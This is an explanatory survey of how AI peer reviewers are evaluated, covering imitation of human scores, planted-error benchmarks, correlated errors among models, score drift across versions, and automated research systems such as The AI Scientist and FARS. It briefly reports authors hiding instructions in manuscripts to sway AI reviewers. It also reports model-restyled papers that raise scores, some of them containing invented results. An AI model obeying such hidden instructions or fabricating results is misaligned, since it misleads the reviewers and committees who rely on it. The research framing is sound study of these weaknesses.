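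Researchers often grade an AI-written review by how closely it resembles human reviews of the same paper. BLEU and ROUGE, two common measures, count shared words and phrases, while BertScore compares meanings. But human reviewers of the same paper often write quite different reviews. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) compared human reviews with one another and found BertScores of only about 12 to 18, on a scale from −100 to 100. Of the four AI systems they tested, AgentReview, which simulates the whole review process, came closest to human reviews in meaning and wording. Yet the scores it gave papers correlated only weakly with those from human reviewers, at 0.01 to 0.20.

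*Style over Substance?* (2026) tested how closely AI models match human review scores on 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. For each paper, the researchers set one human reviewer aside, then compared that person's score and the scores from several AI models with the average of the other reviewers' scores. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882 and the human reviewers reached 0.835. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash matched less closely than the humans did.

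This does not make Claude a better reviewer than a person. Individual opinions vary a lot, and a program can come close to the average just by staying near the middle of the scale. Take Cortes and Lawrence's estimates for NeurIPS 2014, and assume that scores follow a bell curve. A program that gave every paper the same average score, without reading any of them, would typically miss the mean of three reviewers by 1.07 points. A fourth human reviewer would miss it by 1.13. (Claude was doing more than this, since it could partly tell accepted papers from rejected ones.)

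An AI reviewer can also match the human decision on a paper and still give its author a review that does not explain that decision. *Beyond Final Decisions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models write a summary, a critique and suggestions for each paper and then decide whether to accept it. The summaries, critiques and suggestions mostly agreed with one another, but they did not consistently support the decision.

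### A perfect imitator

Suppose that a human score has three parts:

score = quality + shared bias + noise

Shared bias is a preference that most reviewers in a field have in common, and noise is whatever differs from one reviewer to the next. Suppose Paper A has a quality of 7, but reviewers take off 2 points because its approach is unorthodox, so its average score is 5. Paper B has a quality of 6, but reviewers add 1 point because it is fashionable, so its average score is 7.

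If one person reviews each paper, and the noise in the scores is independent with a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.12. Paper A is better, but its expected score is 2 points lower than B's, which is 0.94 standard deviations, so it outscores B about 17% of the time.

Suppose an AI reviewer learns from a huge number of such scores. Nothing in a paper determines the noise in its scores, so the AI can't predict that noise and makes the smallest errors by predicting quality plus bias. It gives A a 5 and B a 7 every time, so it never prefers A, the better paper, which had a one-in-six chance of being preferred under human review.

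Grading the AI reviewer against new human scores would not reveal the problem, because it would score better than a reviewer that knew the papers' true qualities. Its average squared error on these two papers would be 2.25, which is the variance of the noise and the lowest error possible. The reviewer that knew the true qualities would differ from the average human score by 2 points on A and 1 point on B, so its average squared error would be 4.75 (2.25 + (2² + 1²)/2).

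Imitation helps when reviewers share no bias. Paper A would then beat B 68% of the time with human reviewers and every time with the imitator. Adding human reviewers also reduces noise but not bias, so with three per paper, A's chance of beating B in the biased case falls from 17% to 5%. It is hard to say how much noise and shared bias real conferences have, because Cortes and Lawrence's model counts shared bias as quality.

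### Scores for ICLR 2026 papers

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, looked at finer distinctions than acceptance or rejection. They took 300 ICLR 2026 submissions on similar topics. The conference had rejected 100, accepted 100 as posters, and chosen 100 for oral presentation, which only about 4% of accepted papers received. Three AI models reviewed every paper with the same instructions and no web access. The table gives the median scores.

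| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average for each paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none separated the outstanding papers from the merely accepted ones. Gemini also scored much more generously, giving 16 of the rejected papers an 8, which means "accept, good paper". The models' written reviews mentioned missing comparisons with existing methods more often than human reviews did, and computing costs less often.

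The human scores had an unfair advantage, because the conference used them in choosing the oral papers. They are also averages of several reviews, while each model wrote one review and had to pick from six possible scores. The choice of oral papers may also be mostly noise, as it was at NeurIPS in 2021. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez therefore do not take the result as proof that models cannot recognise excellent work. Still, scores that bunch at 6 are little help in picking the best papers, even if those are not the oral papers.

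### Planting errors

In a planted-error test, researchers insert errors into real papers and count how many a reviewer finds, so they don't need human reviews as an answer key. Teo and colleagues first had a language model rewrite random sentences, but some changes undermined a paper's main claim while others affected only trivial details, so they needed a way to tell how serious each error was.

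Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each paper into a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are the paper's claims, evidence, methods, theorems and experimental details, with links between related nodes. A node's distance is the number of links between it and the nearest main claim, and errors at shorter distances should be more serious. GPT-4.1 then rewrote one passage at each distance to contradict the original, and each contradiction went into a separate copy of the paper. One paper, for example, argued that an image-recognition model could defend itself against attacks without outside help. The contradiction at distance 0 reversed this claim, while the one at distance 3 changed the experiment's settings.

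The method produced 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from five AI conferences. An AI judge decided whether each review had caught the contradiction. In a check, the judge missed about 13% of the cases where a review had caught it, so the detection rates may be slightly too low.

Teo and colleagues also built a reviewer that goes through a paper three times, first to outline it, then to take detailed notes, and finally to write the review. When it wrote four reviews of each paper, at least one of them caught the error in 73% of cases at distance 0, 47% at distance 1 and 21% at distance 4. Overall, it caught 41% of errors with four reviews and 28% with one. Three older systems caught about 6% each. Part of the gap came from the underlying model, since one of the older systems rose from 6% to 16% when the researchers switched it to Claude Sonnet 4, the model their own reviewer used.

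The reviewer built into The AI Scientist was another of the older systems. On ICML 2025 papers, its scores correlated with human scores about as well as the new system's did (0.44 and 0.43), but it caught less than a sixth as many contradictions. A developer who compared only the correlations would have thought the two systems equally good.

Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI system on 783 errors that a language model had planted in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. Their benchmark, SPECS, is named after the five criteria in the table. The first column of percentages is for a model that reviewed each paper from a single prompt.

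| Criterion | Planted errors | Single prompt | AAAI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The system did worst on significance. The stage devoted to that criterion found 53% of the errors, but the system left some of them out of the final review. The score was also low partly because some of the planted errors were questionable, and a reviewer that sensibly ignored a trivial flaw would have lost marks. Two people inspected a sample of 35 planted errors and agreed that 22 were real errors a reviewer should report. For significance, they agreed on only three of seven.

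### What planted errors have shown

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half of them in astrophysics and half in machine learning. OpenReviewer, which learned by imitating human reviews in machine learning, found 1.7% of the errors in that field, while GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81%. OpenReviewer is a far smaller model, so the gap can't be attributed to imitation alone. Still, a model can evidently learn to write like a reviewer without learning to find a paper's errors.

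Instructions made a large difference even when the model and tools stayed the same. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 29% of the astrophysics errors when asked in one sentence for a referee report, and 61% when given a long list of checks. With the short prompt, it ran no calculations, although it could have. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, has to open the papers that a manuscript cites. It caught 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 27%.

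Detection rates mean little without a count of false alarms, because a reviewer that objected to every sentence would catch every error. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore also ran the reviewers on clean copies. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the criticisms were clearly false. Criticisms of the mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system found 71. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, got almost the same top rate, 71.6%, with papers from eight fields. Litvak did not measure false alarms, but the systems that found more errors also tended to write more comments. One version of GPT-5.5 wrote 704 comments and found 66 of the errors.

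Together, the systems found 93 of Litvak's errors. In the seven they all missed, Litvak had deleted something instead of changing it. One paper, for instance, no longer stated that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful reviewer should ask whether the authors ran many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

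A detection rate depends on the errors as much as on the reviewer. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them, and it took several attempts to make harder ones. Language models can also leave traces when they plant errors. Teo and colleagues had people read 50 of their planted contradictions, and 34% did not follow naturally from the surrounding text, which could make them easier to detect.

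Teo and colleagues tested their reviewer on real errors, using 211 papers withdrawn from arXiv, each with a comment from its authors explaining why. The reviewer raised a similar problem in 26% of cases and exactly the same problem in 16%. Since these errors were serious enough to prompt withdrawal, the fairest comparison is with planted contradictions of a main claim, of which a single review caught 61%.

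The AI Scientist's reviewer identified the exact problem in 9% of the withdrawn papers and 6.5% of the planted contradictions, so Teo and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that every system did worse on real mistakes. The two sets of papers also differed in other ways. Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, and many were long, whereas the new reviewer reads at most ten pages of main text closely. In mathematics it found a similar problem in 35% of papers of up to ten pages but only 14% of those with more than 20. Some of the authors' comments were also too vague to match. One mentioned only a flaw in Lemma 9, and although the AI review had questioned the same lemma, the judge did not count this as an exact match. Planted errors are probably easier to spot than real ones, but this comparison cannot show by how much.

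Another option is to look for mistakes that nobody has reported. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that reviewed 2,500 published AI papers and flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes in each, more than half of them in mathematics and formulas. People can check whether the flagged mistakes are real, but without a complete list of errors they cannot tell how many the checker missed.

### Grading by what happens later

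Researchers can also compare an AI reviewer's verdict with what later happened to the paper. In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to imitate human reviews of 16,861 AI papers, then rewarded it for ratings that matched later citations. The target rating was a paper's citation count divided by five, capped at 10. The model received a bonus for giving a high rating to a paper with more than 150 citations.

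One study tested AI reviewers on papers that a conference had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere. The cleanest test covers 218 papers that became public after the underlying model's training data ended. Human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.39 with later citations, compared with 0.60 for the model that had only imitated people and 0.65 for the model that had also trained on citations. So most of the improvement over human reviewers came from imitation. This is consistent with the imitating model having dropped much of the noise in human scores, but the test does not prove that explanation.

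(Rasool and colleagues' headline correlation of 0.78 is less informative, because it covers only the 1,000 most cited of the 2,365 papers in the full test set. On the full set the figure was 0.61.)

Nguyen and colleagues checked whether AI reviewers write more comments about weaker papers. They compared papers from opposite ends of the quality range, such as highly cited papers and rejected papers that no other venue had published. Their best system wrote more comments about the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. Its rate was highest (94%) when human scores defined which papers were weak and lowest (66%) when rejected papers were paired with ones that conferences had singled out for recognition, although these figures come from small samples. The papers dated from 2021 and 2022, so the models may have learned in training which ones had become well known.

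Citations have an advantage over reviewers' scores because they reflect what many researchers later found useful. But they have biases too, and if a fashionable topic attracts citations as well as high scores, paper B keeps its bonus. Rasool and colleagues themselves describe citations as a noisy measure of attention, not of rigour or novelty. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that authors' rankings of their own submissions predict later citations better than reviewers' scores do.

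Replication would be a more direct test of whether a result is correct. A good AI reviewer should give lower marks for soundness to studies that later fail to replicate. But researchers have repeated relatively few studies, and, as in Lee's example, whether a replication succeeded can depend on how they define success. Researchers who test an AI reviewer on new papers may also have to wait years for replication results, and if they use old papers instead, the model's training data may already include reports of the failed replications.

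### Whether a paper matters

None of these planted errors tests whether an AI reviewer can judge a paper's importance. A researcher can insert an equation they know is false, but cannot make a paper unimportant by changing a sentence. Even the significance errors in SPECS mainly concern how accurately a paper describes its relation to earlier work, so catching them is closer to fact-checking. Zubeldia and colleagues left novelty and significance out of their test because neither has a clear right answer.

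The limited evidence suggests that AI reviewers are weak at judging novelty, as respondents to the AAAI survey complained. Teo and colleagues sorted the criticisms in reviews by subject and found that human reviewers concentrated on novelty and clarity, while the team's own system concentrated on whether the work was valid. But a system that rarely mentions novelty might still be able to judge it, and might do so if given different instructions.

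To find out whether AI reviewers learn to recognize important work or only what the field prefers, researchers would need a measure of importance that does not come from those preferences. Scores, awards and citations all depend on what other researchers value, so an unorthodox paper could do badly on all three even if it is important.

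## Agreement among AI reviewers and how their scores can be gamed

Conferences send each paper to several reviewers because one person often notices what another misses. A second AI reviewer is inexpensive, but it adds little if it detects the same things as the first. Shared tendencies also make AI reviewers easier to manipulate, because an author who learns what raises one reviewer's score may be able to raise the others' scores in the same way.

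### How similar AI reviews are

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Detection software had labelled 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. They turned each review into a list of numbers that reflects its content and wording, so that two reviews making similar points in similar language get a similarity close to 1. They then averaged the similarity between reviews of the same paper, to measure how much reviewers repeat one another, and between reviews of different papers, to measure how much of a review would fit any paper.

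Across different papers, the reviews labelled as AI-generated had an average similarity of 0.486, against 0.467 for the rest. That is a small difference, and it roughly halved when Baumann and colleagues compared only reviews of similar length. They found larger differences when they had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 of the papers themselves:

| Reviews compared | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
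| Same paper, whole review | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Same paper, weaknesses and questions only | 0.658 | 0.835 |
| Different papers, whole review | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |

The second row matters most because it leaves out the summaries and praise, which are bound to be similar for the same paper. Some of the similarity came from stock phrases. Claude used "how does the method handle" for 22% of the papers, while no stock phrase appeared in more than 1% of the human reviews. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that part of the similarity also comes from giving both models the same instructions.

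Two reviewers can also use similar language to make different criticisms. In their study of *Nature*-family papers, Kim and colleagues therefore paired each criticism with every criticism from the same paper's other reviewers. They counted a pair as a match if both made the same objection to the same part of the paper. About 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with 3% of pairs from two human reviewers, even though the three AI models were each from a different company.

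Those percentages exaggerate the difference because they fall as reviews contain more criticisms, even if the reviewers agree just as much. Two reviewers who make the same four criticisms match on only four of the 16 possible pairs (25%), and two who make the same nine match on only nine of 81 (11%). The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and the human reviews 8.8. Each AI criticism had about 0.9 matches in another AI review (0.21 × 4.2), and each human criticism had about 0.3 in another human review (0.03 × 8.8). By this rough calculation, AI reviewers repeated one another about three times as much as people did, rather than the seven times the percentages suggest.

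The reviews that conferences receive are also becoming more alike. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used a language model to list the problems that each review raised, then divided the number that two reviews shared by the length of the shorter list. At ICLR this overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviewers raised slightly more problems each in 2027, but a third review added only 5.46 new ones to the first two, down from 6.12. (Gusev also had AI models write all of the paper's text and code.)

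AI probably explains part of the rise. For the latest two conferences, two reviews that detection software flagged as AI-written overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. A shared writing style cannot explain the whole gap, because overlap rose by less than one percentage point when a model rewrote older human reviews without changing their points. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used AI without the software detecting it. The software also wrongly flagged 39.5% of human-written reviews that AI had only polished.

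### What another reviewer is worth

Suppose *n* reviewers score a paper, their errors are all of similar size, and any two of those errors have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, one reviewer's error tells us nothing about another's, and if ρ is 1, they all make the same mistake. Averaging the scores of *n* independent reviewers divides the variance of the error by *n*. When errors are correlated, it divides the variance by a smaller number, which we can treat as the effective number of reviewers:

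effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For example, if ρ is 0.5, four reviewers are worth only 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent ones. The table gives other cases.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 4 reviewers | 10 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of independent reviews can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between AI reviewers' scores. At a correlation of 0.5, a million AI reviews of a paper would be equivalent to about two independent ones.

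The value of 0.5 is only an assumption. Measuring ρ for overall scores would require knowing each paper's true quality, which nobody does. Baumann and colleagues instead report how closely the scores agree with each other. On their 60 papers, the correlation was 0.49 between GPT-5.1's scores and Claude's, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores.

The formula needs the correlation between reviewers' errors, but 0.49 is the correlation between their scores, and good reviewers' scores also agree because they are right. Two perfect reviewers, for example, would always give the same score and never make an error. If a score is simply quality plus an error unrelated to quality, a correlation of 0.49 between scores is compatible with any correlation between errors from 0 to 0.49. Four such reviewers could therefore be worth anywhere from 1.6 to 4 independent ones.

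AI reviewers agreed with human reviewers about as well as the humans agreed with one another. The correlation between AI and human scores was 0.15, and the correlation between different human reviewers' scores for the same papers was 0.14. Taken separately, GPT-5.1 had a correlation of 0.26 with human reviewers and Claude 0.12. If the two models agreed only about qualities that people also notice, their scores should have had a correlation of about 0.22 with each other (0.26 × 0.12/0.14), but the actual figure was more than twice that. The additional agreement could be a shared bias, or it could be real flaws that human reviewers missed, and 60 papers are too few for a precise estimate.

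Baumann and colleagues see a practical drawback to the similarity of AI reviews, whose scores predicted ICLR's decisions less well than human scores did. They compared accepted and rejected papers that had both human and AI reviews. An accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one 82% of the time, and a higher average AI score only 71% of the time. Most reviews were human, though, so the human averages usually combined more opinions. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap narrowed to 80% versus 75%. The conference also used these scores to make its decisions, so the comparison cannot show which reviewers were right.

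### The same criticism with a different verdict

AI reviewers that make the same criticisms can still disagree about how much those criticisms matter. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, describes a paper that won an award at ICML 2026. Four AI models noticed the same discrepancy between its abstract and a later section, but they rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2 on a scale from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance).

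Some AI reviewers can be much harsher than others. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compares six AI reviewers on the same 150 papers. The most generous rated 99% of the papers "weak accept" or better, while the strictest rated 7% that highly. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, gave four models 200 articles that *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and other leading journals had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them.

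A conference could correct for differences in severity by using each model only to rank papers, but the six AI reviewers in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* often ranked papers differently too. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. A paper's chances can therefore depend heavily on which model a conference uses, even when AI reviewers are too alike in what they criticise.

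### Asking the same model again

A single model can also give the same paper different scores. In *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), a test published in October 2026 by researchers at the University of Auckland, AI models reviewed 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for a little over 30%.

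Voss's conclusion that AI review lacks the most basic requirement of a reliable evaluation system is too harsh, because ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard. A model that gave its usual score 94% of the time, independently on each run, would give ten identical scores for only about 54% of papers (0.94¹⁰). The differences were also small, with scores staying within one point across all ten runs for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model. Still, one point can decide whether a borderline paper is accepted, and an author would have reason to complain if a second run of the same program would have reversed the decision.

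An AI judge can be consistent without being accurate. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of AI agents on open research problems, used AI judges to grade the papers the agents wrote. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the papers the same overall grade in all four runs, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. A strict judge can achieve this consistency partly by failing nearly every paper, and GPT-6 Astra passed none on the stricter of the test's standards.

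A majority vote among repeated runs reduces random variation but doesn't remove mistakes the model makes every time. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) reports a trial with ten runs per model, in which the majority verdict was on average less than 0.3 percentage points more accurate than a single run. The formula predicts such a small gain when ρ is close to 1.

### When the model changes

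Replacing a model with a newer version can change the scores far more than running the old one again. Guo had successive versions of the same models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027 before the conference made its decisions. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, put 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers on the accept side of the scale, while Opus 5.5, released that September, put only 10% there. Between two versions of Google's Gemini, the share fell from 68% to 15% on 60 papers. Neither newer version accepted a paper that the older one had rejected.

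Random variation cannot explain this. When Guo ran the same version twice on about two dozen papers, at most five switched between acceptance and rejection, and only one did for each of the two Claude versions. Even when Guo told the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers in that smaller sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

The two Claude versions agreed much better about which papers were stronger than about how many to accept. On 57 papers, their percentile ranks had a correlation of 0.73, although the shares they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. A conference could therefore let each version pick its own top 30% instead of applying a fixed pass mark. When Guo tried this on 56 papers, the versions agreed on about 46, compared with 32 under their ordinary ratings.

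That adjustment makes two versions more consistent with each other, but Guo found no clear improvement in how well the selections matched human scores. A conference that uses a score threshold would have to test that threshold against human decisions each time the model changes, and Anthropic alone released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026.

### Raising a score without improving the science

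Baumann and colleagues also tested whether a paper could earn a better score without better research. They had language models restyle 60 papers without running any new experiments. AI reviewers then rated the papers an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. Scores rose with all three reviewer models, which came from two companies.

An increase of 0.45 is smaller than the usual difference between two AI reviewers (GPT-5.1's average score was 7.3 and Claude's was 6.1). It would matter mainly for borderline papers, but a selective conference has many of those. The gain also came from more than style. Baumann and colleagues read five of the papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but some papers now contained invented results or an unproved theorem, and submitting those papers would be misconduct.

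*Style over Substance?* isolates style more carefully. It compares confident and cautious versions of 504 papers, using several automatic checks to confirm that the scientific content stayed the same. AI reviewers consistently preferred the confident versions. Sounding like a native English speaker mattered much less, and its effect varied between models. However, the cautious versions contained about nine times as many expressions of doubt as the originals and did worst on the check for factual consistency. Some of the preference for confident versions may therefore reflect a penalty for unusually heavy hedging, or for claims that had actually become weaker.

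Guo found little sign that a preference for confidence leads AI reviewers to penalize authors for being honest about their work's weaknesses. Deleting the authors' statements of limitations from 21 papers barely changed the ranks that three AI models gave them.

Some authors have tried the cruder approach of hiding instructions in their manuscripts to make AI reviewers more favourable. Most conferences forbid this and reject papers in which they find such instructions. Restyling is harder to police, because conferences generally allow authors to use AI to improve their writing. It may also make scientists' writing more alike. The restyled papers in Baumann and colleagues' test were more similar to one another than the originals, and if AI reviewers keep rewarding one style, authors have a reason to adopt it.

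### Mixed panels and reviews without scores

One possible remedy is to combine models from different companies, since their reviewing habits differ. In Guo's sample, GPT models criticised papers for claiming more than their evidence supported in 50% to 79% of their reviews, while Gemini models did so in 17% to 33%. The newer Gemini models reported mathematical or technical errors more often than the GPT models did. In Litvak's planted-error test, the systems together found many more errors than the best one did alone. But Kim and colleagues' three models also came from different companies, and they still repeated one another far more than people did.

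Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel looks more promising. Kim and colleagues found that an AI reviewer's criticism matched a person's in only about 5% of pairs, close to the rate for two people. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were unlike anything a human reviewer had written, and the scientists rated 82% of these as correct. Authors would lose much more if AI reviewers replaced the whole panel. Three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that human reviewers had criticised, but made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms.

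Another option is to have AI write reviews without scores, as AAAI did. Authors then have no score to inflate, and a new model version cannot push papers below a fixed pass mark. But the criticisms can still imply a verdict. Guo removed all scores and recommendations from reviews by the two Claude versions, then had GPT-6.1 Sol rate the papers from the remaining text alone. GPT-6.1 Sol put more than a third of the papers on the accept side when it read the older version's reviews, but only 1% when it read the newer version's.

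The newer version found more to criticise. After Guo put the reviews into a common neutral format, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and those by Opus 4.6 listed 12. Another model checked these criticisms against the papers and found support for 83% of the newer version's points and 87% of the older one's. A committee member who reads 27 mostly accurate complaints may well think worse of a paper than one who reads 12, even if the reviews give no score. Guo therefore suggests having AI reviewers find possible problems and rank papers, and having people decide how much each problem matters.

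### Comparing AI with human inconsistency

Defenders of AI reviewers point out that human reviewers are inconsistent too. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) draws on reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one set of reviewers scored one paper above another, an independent set ranked them in the same order only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *APRES* (2026) reports that AI evaluations can be significantly more consistent than human review, especially when the models belong to the same family. This consistency benefits authors who want equal treatment, although models of the same family are also the most likely to share mistakes.

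AI reviewers may agree with human reviewers more than human reviewers agree with one another. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5's rankings had a correlation of 0.44 with the average score of two human reviewers, while a third human's scores had a correlation of 0.23 with the same average. The uncertainty is large enough that the true difference could be zero, and matching the human average does not prove good judgement.

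People can be influenced too. *Style over Substance?* cites earlier studies in which writing style and command of English affected human reviewers, and Baumann and colleagues note that groups of researchers have colluded to approve one another's papers. But they argue that human errors partly cancel out because they are spread among many people with different expertise, and that a trick that works on one reviewer may fail with the next. A weakness in a widely used model would affect every paper it reviews.

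This reply is convincing for careless mistakes and personal dislikes. It is weaker for prejudices that a whole field shares, because adding human reviewers does not cancel those out. Score correlations cannot show whether AI reviewers' errors are more strongly correlated than human reviewers' errors. Tests with planted errors could, at least for unambiguous mistakes. Researchers would need to give the same altered papers to several people and several AI models, then count how often two people missed the same error and how often two models did.

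## What AI research systems have produced and where they failed

AI research systems have written hundreds of complete papers, mostly in computer science, where a program can run the experiments. Developers have often shown only the best of these papers or had an AI reviewer grade them. Human experts who have examined several batches that include the weak papers rate the work much lower. The newest models, however, make almost no mistakes on short, well-defined calculations.

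### How The AI Scientist makes a paper

Yamada and colleagues described The AI Scientist in *Nature* in March 2026. A person gives the system a subfield of machine learning, and a language model proposes ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The system then searches a database of papers and discards ideas that closely resemble published work. In the earlier version, the model also scores its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility.

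The earlier version starts from working code that people supply and runs up to five experiments in order. The later version writes its own code and explores many variants in parallel. It first gets a simple implementation to run, then tunes the settings, tests the main idea, and removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. After each stage, a language model picks the most promising variant as the starting point for the next. Each experiment can run for at most an hour, which keeps the studies small.

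The system writes the paper by filling in a conference template from its notes and plots, and runs up to 20 rounds of literature searches to find work to cite. The later version usually takes from several hours to more than 15 hours to finish a paper.

The system then reviews its own paper. A model writes five separate reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject. Yamada and colleagues tested this reviewer on ICLR papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. Its balanced accuracy was 66%, which is the average of the share of accepted papers it accepted and the share of rejected papers it rejected. Balanced accuracy is also 66% when one 2021 NeurIPS committee's decisions are judged against the other's, so Yamada and colleagues call the AI reviewer comparable to human reviewers.

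AI and human reviewers make opposite mistakes, though. The AI reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while one NeurIPS committee accepted only 17% of the papers that another had rejected. At ICLR's 2025 acceptance rate of 32%, the conference would have accepted only about 43% of the papers that the AI reviewer accepted. This weakens one of the main reasons for optimism about the system, because the finding that its papers improve with newer models is based on this reviewer's scores.

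### The workshop trial

The test with human reviewers took place at an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning. The team gave The AI Scientist the workshop's theme, filtered its outputs at each stage, and submitted three manuscripts that fitted the topic, had working code and were correctly formatted. Nobody edited the ideas, code or text. The workshop reviewed 43 papers, and the reviewers knew that some came from an AI system but not which ones.

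One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, for an average of 6.33. That was above the usual threshold for acceptance and put the paper in the top 45% of submissions. It reported a negative result, which suited the workshop. The other two papers fell short. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the successful paper, but the team withdrew it, having decided before the trial to withdraw every AI-generated submission regardless of its scores. The team did not want to set a precedent before scientists had agreed on rules for such work.

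The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If three ordinary submissions each had that chance, at least one would get in 97% of the time, and about two would get in on average. So the trial shows that the system could sometimes write a passable workshop paper, after people had discarded its weaker attempts. The team's researchers thought one of the three papers was good enough for a workshop and none was good enough for the main conference. Newer models have long since overtaken those used in the trial, so the result gives little evidence of what a similar system could do now.

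Two companies reported similar successes in 2025. Autoscience announced that its system, Carl, had written short papers that passed review at an ICLR workshop. By the company's account, its staff decided at certain points whether Carl should continue, and they checked the citations and formatting. Intology's system, Zochi, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, which is a much harder test than a workshop. But people helped to prepare Zochi's manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

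Kirgis and colleagues also point out that generating papers is cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. One acceptance is therefore weak evidence of how often a system produces good research. Yamada and colleagues did better by reporting all three of their submissions and stating that they had sent papers to no other venue.

### 166 papers in 17 days

The company Analemma avoided the problem by publishing everything its system wrote. The Fully Automated Research System, or FARS, began its run on 12 February 2026, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced 166 papers on 67 topics in AI in 417 hours. The run cost about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper. People supplied nine starting topics, but more than half the papers were on other subjects that the system found itself. An automatic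 check screened each proposal, but if drafts of a proposal kept failing, FARS went ahead with the best one.

The papers' first grades came from PaperReview.ai, a free AI reviewer from Stanford. Its developers trained it to imitate the scores in ICLR 2025 reviews. According to its website, *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, its scores correlate with one human reviewer's at 0.42, while two human reviewers' scores correlate at 0.41. As with other systems that imitate reviewers, matching human scores does not show that it can tell good papers from bad.

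Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* They ran 102 FARS papers through the AI reviewer, along with 100 papers that ICLR accepted in 2025 and 100 that it rejected. The table shows the results alongside the average scores from human reviewers, which for FARS come from a separate study by Tang and colleagues.

| Papers | AI reviewer | Human reviewers |
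|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, accepted | 5.59 | 6.54 |
| ICLR 2025, rejected | 5.34 | 5.02 |
| FARS | 5.06 | 3.17 |

The AI reviewer scored accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones on average. If its scores follow a bell curve, it would score a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human scores had an advantage in separating the two groups because they had helped decide which papers were accepted, but the AI reviewer also had an advantage because it was trained on reviews for the same conference. A grade of 5.06 therefore shows that FARS papers look somewhat like ordinary conference submissions, but not how close they are to acceptance. It also cannot show whether the experiments took place as described, because the AI reviewer is given only the manuscript.

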